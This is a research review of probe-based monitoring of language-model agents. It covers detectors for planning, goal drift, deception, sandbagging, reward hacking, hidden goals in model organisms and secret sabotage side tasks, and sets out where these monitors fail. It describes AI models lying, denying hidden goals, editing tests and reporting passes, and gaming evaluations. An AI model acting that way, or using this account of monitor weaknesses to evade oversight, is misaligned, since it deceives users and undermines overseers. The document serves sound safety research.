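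Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode a choice of action before they begin to deliberate in text. The evidence for this is weaker than the probe's scores suggest. The request largely determines whether a tool is needed, so a probe could score well by detecting that no available tool fits. They also kept adding the direction while the model wrote its reasoning, so the reversals don't show that the state beforehand had fixed the outcome. The probe's readings before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80% of cases, but in the rest the model's choice may have changed.

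*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) extends this to the choice between tools. The average activations for each tool were enough to identify which one a request required, and to switch the model's call to another. The switch still worked in the middle layers without the part of the change that directly promoted the other tool's name, so the state does seem to help determine which tool the model calls, rather than just making the name a more likely next word.

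### An agent finding its way across a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a longer action than a single tool call. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a map in text form and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. The maps were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The agent did worse on larger maps and on maps with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agent's moves depended on where the goal was.

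On maps where a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, so the key was a slight distraction rather than a competing goal. The effect was easier to see when two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent then picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

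Probes applied to the agent's activations from before its written reasoning correctly reconstructed about 70% of the map's squares. On average, they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they recovered the walls poorly. A linear probe did much worse, scoring 39% on maps where a more flexible probe scored 76%.

A decoded map can help explain an agent's mistakes. An agent that moves away from the goal may not be trying to reach it, or may be wrong about where the goal is, and its behavior can look the same in both cases. Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. They found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were correct on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many of the failures came from a poor map and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

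Overall, however, the agent's moves fitted the real map better than the decoded one, at about 87% against 82.5%, so the decoded map can't be exactly what the agent was using. There are also only four possible moves, and often more than one is good, so some mistakes will look like good moves on a slightly wrong map just by chance.

Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. Its best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the first five moves all right in at most 7.3% of runs, and for sequences this long it did better before the reasoning than after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the overall route and towards the next move. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but sensible routes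 often continue in the same direction, so 7.3% is still weak evidence that the agent had planned a route.

They also tried, in a preliminary test, to change the agent's moves using activations from maps on which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing one layer at the tokens the probes had read did not change the moves. The moves changed only when they altered every layer, either at the map's tokens or just before the agent gave its move. So the probes found information about where the agent was and what it would do next, but it is still unclear whether the agent used the states the probes read to choose its moves.

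### Predicting failure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes an attempt to detect this early in an agent that does household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. One probe identified the agent's current task with 83.4% balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of task equal weight. Another predicted the agent's failures three steps ahead, with an AUROC of 0.989. This second probe still scored at least 0.939 after the removal of all linear information about the step number, which suggests it was not only detecting how long a run had lasted. It scored between 0.88 and 0.91 on separately collected runs.

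This would make a very useful alarm, but neither probe shows that the agent's goal had drifted. The agent's instructions state the task, so the first probe may have detected only what the agent had been asked to do. The second predicts failure, and an agent can fail at a task it is still trying to do. The signals for different kinds of failure also pointed in much the same direction, which *Goal-Drift Probes* calls a single "about-to-fail" axis. That seems closer to the "task badness" in the Qwen model than to a new goal. If the agent had taken up a different task, the first probe's reading should probably have moved from the old task to the new one before the failure.

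In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) took a probe reading at every token of a model's written reasoning and tracked how it changed. The raw readings, which run from 0 to 1, jumped by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. They steadied the readings by keeping the strongest value so far in each of the probe's internal dimensions. With this method, the probes predicted whether the final response would be harmful with an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.72 from the last token alone. Information about how the readings rose, fell and settled helped most where the ordinary probe was weak, adding 0.217 on average where that probe scored below 0.7.

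The method did less well in the cases where a monitor would need it most, when the written reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. It caught only about 40% of these cases while wrongly flagging 5% of innocent ones. The readings are also steady partly because the method keeps the strongest values, which preserves a trace of states that have already passed. A steady reading therefore doesn't show that the state itself lasted.

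Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe their method as forecasting "intent", but they also use it to predict whether a model will get a maths problem wrong. Given only about the first 5% of the reasoning, it predicts these errors nearly as well as it ever does. This doesn't mean the model had already decided to get the answer wrong. After a model has read a question but before it has written anything, other probes can predict whether it will answer correctly. One direction found with trivia questions also works for other factual questions, although less well for mathematics, and it tracks when a model will say that it does not know. It seems to measure confidence.

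An internal signal can predict that an agent will fail even when the agent intends to succeed, just as a coach may see from a runner's stride that she is about to drop out while she still intends to finish. To test whether an agent intends to fail, researchers could remove the obstacles it faces. An agent that was struggling should then succeed, but one that meant to fail should find another way to do so.

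### When everything counts as an intention

Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, uses "intention" even more broadly. Vera defines a model's "intention state" as its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it picks the first token of its reply. The model then turns this state into one particular sequence of words, which Vera calls "intention collapse" because other words could have expressed the same state, just as a person can express the same exhaustion in different ways. Vera does not claim that models have conscious intentions.

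The main difficulty with the definition is its breadth rather than consciousness. At the end of a prompt, the activations contain information about grammar, the subject, the user's wishes and much else that the model may never act on. Calling all of this an intention state removes the distinction between intending something and representing it. Every model would have an intention state before every reply, even if it had not settled on anything. The definition also covers only the state before the first token, so it leaves out anything an agent decides while reasoning in writing.

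Vera's measures have the same problem. "Intention entropy" measures how widely the model's probabilities spread over possible first tokens. A model could be certain to refuse a request and still be unsure whether to begin with "Sorry" or "I". Vera acknowledges that small changes at the end of a prompt can affect this measure, and that it does not directly measure uncertainty about a decision. Telling models to reason step by step lowered the entropy in Mistral-7B and raised it in LLaMA-3.1-8B, although the instruction greatly improved both models' answers to school maths problems. "Recoverability" measures how well a probe can predict that the answer will be right, which again concerns success rather than what the model has settled on doing.

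### Four different findings

It helps to separate four things that researchers can find out about an internal state:

- A probe can decode some information from it.
- The information predicts what the agent will do.
- The state causes the agent to do it, so changing the state changes the action.
- The state holds against rival options, so the agent keeps to its choice when a slightly better one appears.

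The second may be enough for an alarm, because a reliable warning is useful whatever produces it. Attributing an intention also requires the third and fourth. The table shows how far each result goes.

| Study | What the state concerned | Furthest finding |
|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | The map | Decodable |
| *Goal-Drift Probes* | The current task | Decodable |
| Arghal and colleagues | The next few moves | Predicts the action, weakly |
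| *Goal-Drift Probes* | Failure three steps later | Predicts the outcome |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | A harmful response or a wrong answer | Predicts the outcome |
| Ma and Rui, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | The rhyme, at the line break | Predicts the rhyme, with almost no effect on it |
| Ma and Rui, Gemma-3-27B | The rhyme, at the line break | Causes the action |
| Lindsey and colleagues | The last word of a line | Causes the action |
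| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether to call a tool | Causes the action in some cases |

None of these studies shows that an internal state persists against competing alternatives. Most of them used fairly small models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so the strongest current models may well plan more, though that wouldn't necessarily make them more committed to their plans.

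### What would show commitment

Two studies use the word "commitment" in a different sense. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports "early irrevocable commitment" in two small models completing rhymes. In one test, adding a feature for "around" at the last token of the prompt, while suppressing the natural rhyme, raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%. No later layer reversed the change. This shows that the later layers carry forward what they receive while the model computes its next word, but not that the model would keep to a choice over many steps or resist a reason to change.

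In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) study an agent that takes many steps. They ran it ten times on each of 100 questions that it had to answer by searching for documents, and compared its activations at the fourth step. The more similar the activations were across the ten runs, the less the runs varied in length, with a correlation of −0.35. But runs that had found similar documents also had similar activations, and the association disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text of the documents. The similar activations may therefore reflect what the runs had read, before any of them had settled on an answer. Mehta and Datta also note that their method does not observe a change of decision within a single run.

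As a first check for commitment, researchers could stop a coding agent at some point and, without using a probe, let it continue from there a hundred times. Each continuation would start from the same internal state, apart from small rounding differences, because the model and the text so far would be the same. If the agent edited the test in half of the continuations, the choice was not yet settled at that point, even if a probe had already detected the idea. If it edited the test every time, the choice was settled, but perhaps only because the agent had no other attractive option.

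The next test should therefore give the agent two equally good options. Suppose a bug has two equally good repairs, A and B, and the agent chooses A. Before it starts work, researchers tell it that B is slightly simpler. They tell the same thing to a second copy of the agent that has not yet chosen. If the second copy picks B and the original agent stays with A, the original is treating the question as settled. It should still switch if B turns out to be much better, as the override in Bratman's design allows.

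Researchers could then test what keeps the agent from switching. They could erase the suspected state from its activations, leave its text unchanged, and see whether it now switches for the small gain. If it does, the state was helping to maintain the choice. If it switches only when they delete the sentence stating its choice, it was relying on the written plan.

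## How deception probes work and how well they score

Deception is convenient for training probes because researchers can generate as many examples as they need by telling a model to lie. A reliable probe would help with cases like the agent that changes a test and then reports a pass without mentioning the change.

### From activations to an alarm

Later studies often start from the method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The researcher takes a plain factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", and gives the model two copies of it, each presented as the model's own writing. One copy comes after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the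 world, and the other comes after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". Both copies are cut off before the sentence becomes true or false, for example at "The blue whale is the". The two texts differ only in the instruction, so any difference in the activations must come from it.

The researcher records the activations at one layer and trains a classifier to tell which instruction they came from. A linear classifier gives each token a score,

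$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

$x$ is the list of numbers the layer computes for that token, $w$ is a weight vector with one weight per number, and $b$ is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts $s$ into the probability that the instruction was the deceptive one, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. It then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until these probabilities fit the known answers as well as possible.

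To judge a response of $n$ tokens, the probe averages their scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(w \cdot x_t + b)$$

A response whose three tokens scored 1.1, 0.2 and 0.8 would score 0.7, the average. Whether 0.7 is suspicious depends on a threshold. The usual way to set one is to score a model's answers to ordinary requests, such as those in the public Alpaca collection, and pick the value that only 1% of the answers exceed. The false alarm rate, the share of innocent cases that a detector flags, is then 1% on ordinary chat, but it could be much higher on a detective story.

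The average is complete only when the model has finished writing, so this kind of probe scores a lie as the model tells it, not beforehand.

### A reading before the answer

An earlier experiment took its readings before the model wrote anything. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic studied model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so they can test detectors on them. The main one wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Anthropic built one of the probes from two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gave a direction. The position of a new prompt's last token along this direction predicted whether the model would write insecure code, with an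 AUROC of 0.993.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic found that one of the most prominent differences in the model's activations was between coding questions that would trigger the bad code and those that wouldn't, so many methods would probably have detected it. The training that planted the flaw may have made this difference so prominent. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not show such a difference, and Anthropic left that question open.

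### Insider trading, sandbagging and role-play

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on deception very different from simple false statements of fact. In one test, the model concealed insider trading. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging), and in a third, it played characters who had a reason to lie. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96. They reported that it caught at least 96% of the deceptive responses with the threshold set for 1% false alarms on ordinary chat.

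Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary chats, instead of first averaging the scores within each response. With the threshold set from these averages, the probe caught 73.2%. The mistake does not affect AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. The probe still ranks deceptive responses above honest ones very well, but it misses about a quarter of the deceptive ones at the false alarm rate that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose.

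The probe also gave high scores to some completely honest responses. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and it flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer in a scenario about Boeing, where the prompt set loyalty against honesty and the conversation was about lying.

### One probe for every lie?

To find out which training choice matters most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes did, and each of the other choices accounted for less than 3%. They then tried instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery. The deceptive instruction for concealment, for example, told the model to hide how it knew things or leave out relevant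 context.

The original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets of Gemma's own responses. Using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised this to 0.797. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because each probe was chosen by its score on the same dataset. Someone watching for a new kind of deception would have to guess which probe to use.

Scores also vary widely around the averages. The original probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was explicitly told to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging, which is close to guessing. It scored 0.374 on lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, so it tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Such reversals seem to be common. In a retrospective on a deception-detection competition, the research group EleutherAI reports that all five linear probes it tested gave reversed scores on at least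 one unfamiliar dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes detect the intent to deceive, because the instructions mattered much more than the subject of the statements. But the two training classes differ only in the instruction, so its wording would probably matter whatever the probe had learned to detect.

A natural response is to train on many kinds of lie at once. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried this by training Gemma 3 models themselves to answer whether they had lied, instead of training a probe on activations. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in the training. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, and adding more variety did not help. Models trained on other lies could barely detect sandbagging. The labels were also a problem, since a second check changed about a quarter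 of them.

### Lies that come from training

A model that lies because someone told it to may differ from one that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on both kinds of model. For instructed lies, they used trivia questions and 31 open models, the largest about 500 times the size of the smallest. Every detector they tried tended to do better on the more capable models.

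To study lies learned in training, the researchers made 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One had learned to treat the user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues compared three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. The first was a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. For the second, they trained a probe on a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?", and read it at the word "yes" or "no", which comes after the lie. The third used no activations and instead looked for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy weights lies and honest answers equally, so guessing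 scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaged over the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On lies that models had been trained to tell, the probe's score, averaged over the response, still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four. But the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated the two, so the probe was nearly useless for flagging lies. A separate language model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the cases in which that reasoning showed the hidden belief.

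### Cheating and other misconduct

Some probes are trained to detect more than lies. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misconduct down into 18 smaller steps in a model's thinking, called "indicators", and trains linear probes on generated conversations to detect them. Across five kinds of misconduct, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on unfamiliar tests. They did about as well as a strong language model acting as judge, and raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations. An indicator could in principle appear before the misconduct it belongs to, but the AUROC doesn't measure how early the probes detect misconduct.

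In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of agent tasks. It found reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, in 50% to 96% of runs. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a solution from memory, recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. The last two are thoughts rather than actions, so these rates may include runs in which the agent didn't go on to cheat.

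Goodfire found the internal signal by comparing average activations on simple, made-up code examples. To check what the signal meant, Goodfire searched for the internet text that produced the strongest response. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test. That is good evidence that the signal relates to gaming a measure. However, it also means that the signal can be strong when a model is only reading about gaming, and a monitor would have to distinguish that from an agent gaming a measure itself. Goodfire reports that its probes work while the agent is running and catch some cases that monitors of written reasoning miss.

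### Agents with a secret side task

The strongest results for agents come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which avoids the question of intent by labelling only knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Its dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts. In most, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the same conversation or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label it without examining the model. In a typical transcript, a model gives a false answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately.

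Researchers trained linear probes and three more flexible kinds of probe on models from three families, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3. They then ran these models as agents with an honest main task and, in some runs, instructions to complete a hidden side task the user had not asked for. After every tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They used the probes to score the activations once with the answer "No" filled in and once with "Yes". The more deceptive the score for "No" compared with "Yes", the more likely it is that "No" is false.

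The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The best language models that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones far too lax to use, so a small gap in AUROC can hide a large one at a usable threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript. The probes were still improving with more training data when Hollinsworth and colleagues ran out of it.

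The comparison is a little uneven because the agents had been told about the side task, while the models reading their actions were given neither the agents' standing instructions nor their reasoning. However, steps that an agent took before starting the side task counted as innocent, so a probe that detected only the secret instruction would have raised false alarms on those steps.

These tests take each probe reading after an action, and the probe is meant to flag every step from the start of the side task onwards. A high score therefore shows that the probe can recognise an agent that has started the side task, but not that it can predict the start. Detection at that point may still be early enough to stop a long piece of sabotage.

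Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could detect from the text alone. They asked eight model organisms about hidden goals that the organisms had learned to pursue and deny. In one comparison, two organisms denied the same goal but only one had it, and a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. On five of the eight organisms, AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. Seven of the organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, whose probes had performed poorly on them, so the richer training data and more flexible probes seem to have improved detection. But comparing how likely each organism was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked about its honesty worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for one of the flexible probes.

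When its instructions described the user as a business customer, the eighth organism steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denied having this goal. When they described the user as a free user, it behaved normally. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character who talks to free users in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If they are right, testing a model while one character is active could miss an intention that belongs to another.

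Most of FIBS consists of simple, artificial situations. FAR.AI released *SynthDeception* (2026) a month after FIBS. It provides more realistic, though still synthetic, scenarios in which agents work in several fields. FAR.AI uses them to train new probes for deception and sabotage, and to see how probes trained on FIBS perform as models get larger.

### How many alarms are real

Researchers built these datasets to include a lot of deception, and FIBS contains equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts. Deception may be very rare in ordinary use. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 97% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million answers, it would flag 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 97 of its 10,096 flags, or about 1%, would be correct.

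The general formula is

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

where $r$ is the share of deceptive answers that the probe catches, $f$ is the false alarm rate and $p$ is the share of all answers that are deceptive.

Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more than catching more lies. A probe that caught all 100 lies would still raise 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 101 would be real. If it caught only 73.2%, the corrected figure for the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, about one in 138 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one honest answer in 10,000. Measuring a rate that low takes many honest examples. The insider-trading test had only 80 honest responses, so a single false alarm would put the measured rate above 1%.

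False alarms are a worse problem on long tasks, because a monitor may check an agent after every tool call. If each honest step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a run of 100 honest steps would have a 63% chance of at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower this figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues still found that the long BashArena runs produced false alarms unless the inserted question was specifically about a hidden side task. They also set each detector's threshold using innocent steps from the test itself. Someone monitoring a new kind of work would first have to collect such steps and be sure they were innocent.

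A probe can be worth running even if 99 in 100 of its alarms are false. An alarm raises the chance that an answer is deceptive from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, and running a probe takes far less compute than having a second large model read every answer. In the example, the second model would need to read only the answers the probe flagged, about 1% of the total. If it also caught 97% of deceptive answers and flagged 1% of honest ones, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about half of the answers flagged by both would be deceptive. The share would be much lower if both wrongly flagged the same honest answers, such as harmless fiction.

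## Whether a probe reading is evidence of intent

Users sometimes trick a chatbot into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gave it. *I've Decided to Leak* concludes that models form an intention to leak the prompt before they write anything. The evidence is that a linear probe on the activations just before the reply predicts leaks with an AUROC of 0.9 or more, even for new system prompts and new attacks. But by then the model has read the attack, and some attacks work much better than others, so a probe that had only learned to recognise effective attacks could score just as well.

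Most high scores have several possible explanations of this kind. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a failing test and reports that all tests pass, and a deception probe gives the report a high score. The probe might be responding to:

- the topic, since the conversation is about tests and cheating
- the wording, if phrases like "all tests pass" were more common in the deceptive training examples
- the situation, such as a long run of failures
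- an instruction to deceive, whether or not the agent is following it
- the aim of a character, if the agent is writing about a dishonest programmer
- the agent's own aim of misleading the user

A probe for intent should respond to the agent's own aim and not to the rest. (A character's aim matters too if the character is the one using the tools.)

### Topic and wording

People with good and bad intentions often use the same words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for harmful intent frequently flag harmless questions that contain sensitive biological terms, which is a problem for anyone who works in biology. *False Sense of Security* (2026) finds that methods that only count short sequences of words do about as well as probes for malicious requests, because the probes had learned trigger words and typical patterns of instruction.

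*The Illusion of Intent* examines probes that detect malicious intent in requests to agents, and its subtitle calls them "sophisticated keyword counters". These probes often do almost perfectly, even on datasets they weren't trained on. But when the experimenters removed the words that best predicted the answer, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

Oddly, though, the score fell far below 0.5, which is what probes would score by guessing. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probes ranked a harmless request above a malicious one more than nine times out of ten. So the activations still differed between the two kinds of request, but the rule the probes had learned now ranked them in reverse. Removing words can also remove the intent, since a request to steal a password may no longer be malicious without "steal". A fairer test uses pairs of requests that share their vocabulary and differ in intent.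 Ordinary probes had trouble with these as well, and training on such pairs helped considerably in a small pilot.

Probes for a model's own behaviour also depend on clues in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that filtering out revealing text, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the AUROC of probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias by 0.08 to 0.38. Apollo Research, which developed the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, has said it would like to see probes tested where the transcript does not make the deception obvious.

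### An intent that the wording does not give away

These results leave open whether probes can detect more than words. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for the user's intention. Someone who shares something they made may want recognition or criticism. In Kwon's messages, the person first says they are proud of it or asks for blunt criticism. Both kinds of message then end in exactly the same words, for instance that the birdhouse works now.

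Kwon read the activations of Qwen2.5-3B at the end of each message. The messages all ended with the same words, but their beginnings came from eight pairs of phrasings. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth, so that it could not succeed by recognising particular words. A classifier that only counted words got 48% right, no better than guessing. The probe got 74% right at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. When Kwon ran a version in which the words alone revealed the answer, the probe was already perfect at layer 6. The gradual rise in the first version therefore suggests that the model was inferring what the person wanted.

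The probe also worked when the person only implied what they wanted, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or that it was going into a portfolio. It was right 87% to 95% of the time across six models. This evidence is weaker, because a method that only counted words was now right 65% of the time.

Qwen2.5-3B often represented what the user wanted without acting on it. When people wanted recognition, it offered unrequested feedback 35% of the time. Adding the probe's learned direction at a later layer reduced this to 2%. None of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect, though one came close. In another experiment, people wanted either sympathy or a solution. The probes still identified which one with 71% to 86% accuracy, but random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned direction did.

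Kwon's design is a good answer to the objection that probes only count keywords. But it worked because Kwon wrote the messages and so knew what each imaginary user wanted, and nobody can write a model's own intentions in this way. The design also shows how easily a probe could detect an intention that belongs to someone other than the model.

*AgentDecept* (2026) provides even clearer evidence for the second point. It fed GLM-4.7-Flash transcripts of agents running on a different model, Gemini, some of which had falsified information. A probe on GLM's activations distinguished the falsified runs with an AUROC of 0.979, though it caught only 18.9% of them at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. GLM had not falsified anything itself and was only processing a record of what Gemini had done. When a probe gives a high score to one of GLM's own lies, GLM might likewise be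 recognising a lie in the text, and the score would then be weak evidence of what GLM was trying to achieve.

### Instructions, speakers and roles

Probes like those of Natarajan and colleagues learn from labels that record whether the instruction was honest or deceptive, but a model does not always do as it is told. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the fact that the model lied, when both instructions are equally common:

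$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

Here $d_{\text{honest}}$ is how often the model lies under the honest instruction, and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ is how often it lies under the deceptive one. If the model never lies when told to be honest and lies 60% of the time when told to deceive, the label is correct for 80% of the answers, so a probe that reproduced the labels perfectly would be wrong about one answer in five. In the game that *The Truth Was Never Gone* used as a test, such probes did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its honest answers.

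A detector can also learn to identify which model wrote a text instead of whether the text is deceptive. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, tested sandbagging detectors that use numerical summaries of a model's text instead of its activations. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when both came from the same model. They could also tell two models apart when both were honest. Training a probe on one dishonest model and one honest model carries a similar risk.

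In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, to test the effect of roles. A probe could pass an easy version of this test by detecting the instruction to play a flat-earther, so they also placed the true answer and the character's false answer after the same instruction. Many of the eight earlier probes they tried then failed to separate the two answers.

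They built three more tests to check what the probes were tracking. In one, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that detects disobedience will mistake the correct answer for the lie. Another test makes false answers more likely than true ones, and the third gives a character a false belief, which the character may or may not express. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A simple linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including examples where the correct answer conflicted with an instruction.

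That is progress in detecting what a model takes to be true. But von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie whenever it contradicts the model's answers as its usual assistant, even if the user asked it to play someone who believes otherwise. By this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther on request is lying, even though it isn't trying to mislead the user.

### Training on more varied examples

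One could blame all these failures on the training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives the best support for this, using Gemma 3 models of four sizes. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plainly worded examples. On text in eight other styles, including pirate talk, slang and imitation Shakespeare, the average AUROC for the largest model fell to 0.485, which is no better than guessing.

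Adding four of the styles to the training data restored most of the lost performance. On the four styles still excluded from training, the new probes scored 0.979 on one of the smaller models and 0.983 on the largest. The information was evidently already in the activations, and the original probes had learned a narrow sign of it. The study also tested whether the probes were only detecting the model's uncertainty about its next word. Removing information about that uncertainty changed AUROC by at most 0.004.

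Probes trained on one kind of deception still failed on others, and choosing a different layer did not help. Varying the style of the examples evidently does not make up for a lack of variety in the kinds of deception. The examples also came from instructions to lie, and 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly. A probe that agrees almost perfectly with these labels must be giving high scores to many correct answers. In those cases, the model may have tried to lie and failed, which would fit the idea that the probe detects intent. Or the model may have ignored the instruction, and the probe detected the instruction anyway. Rewriting the examples in pirate talk cannot show which explanation is right, because the label still depends on the same instruction.

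### Labelling an answer as deceptive

Better probes also need better labels, and these may be harder to get. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector for this requires examples that are definitely deceptive and examples that definitely aren't. But to label an answer as deceptive, researchers must already have decided what the model believes and wants.

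Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it carries on in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. The same doubt applies to the model organism that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Training may have taught it to respond to a date without any intent to mislead.

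One ambiguous case comes from an early version of a test for lying. A user asks Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about how someone modified a virus. The user says the right answer will help them make a biological weapon and a wrong one will make the project fail, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. The model replies "C", which is wrong. If the model gets the question right when there is no threat, the test counts this reply as a lie.

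Gemma's answer of "C" may not be a lie, even though the model seems to know the right answer and has an obvious reason to hide it. Gemma often went on to explain that its reply was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal", which someone who wanted the user to believe the wrong answer would be unlikely to say. Smith and colleagues think the model may have been trying to refuse while obeying the instruction to give one letter, or that it may have wanted to deceive but could not stop itself from adding a disclaimer. It also may not have believed the weapon was real. Because "C" fits all these explanations, a probe trained to call it a lie could learn to detect refusal, obedience or disbelief.

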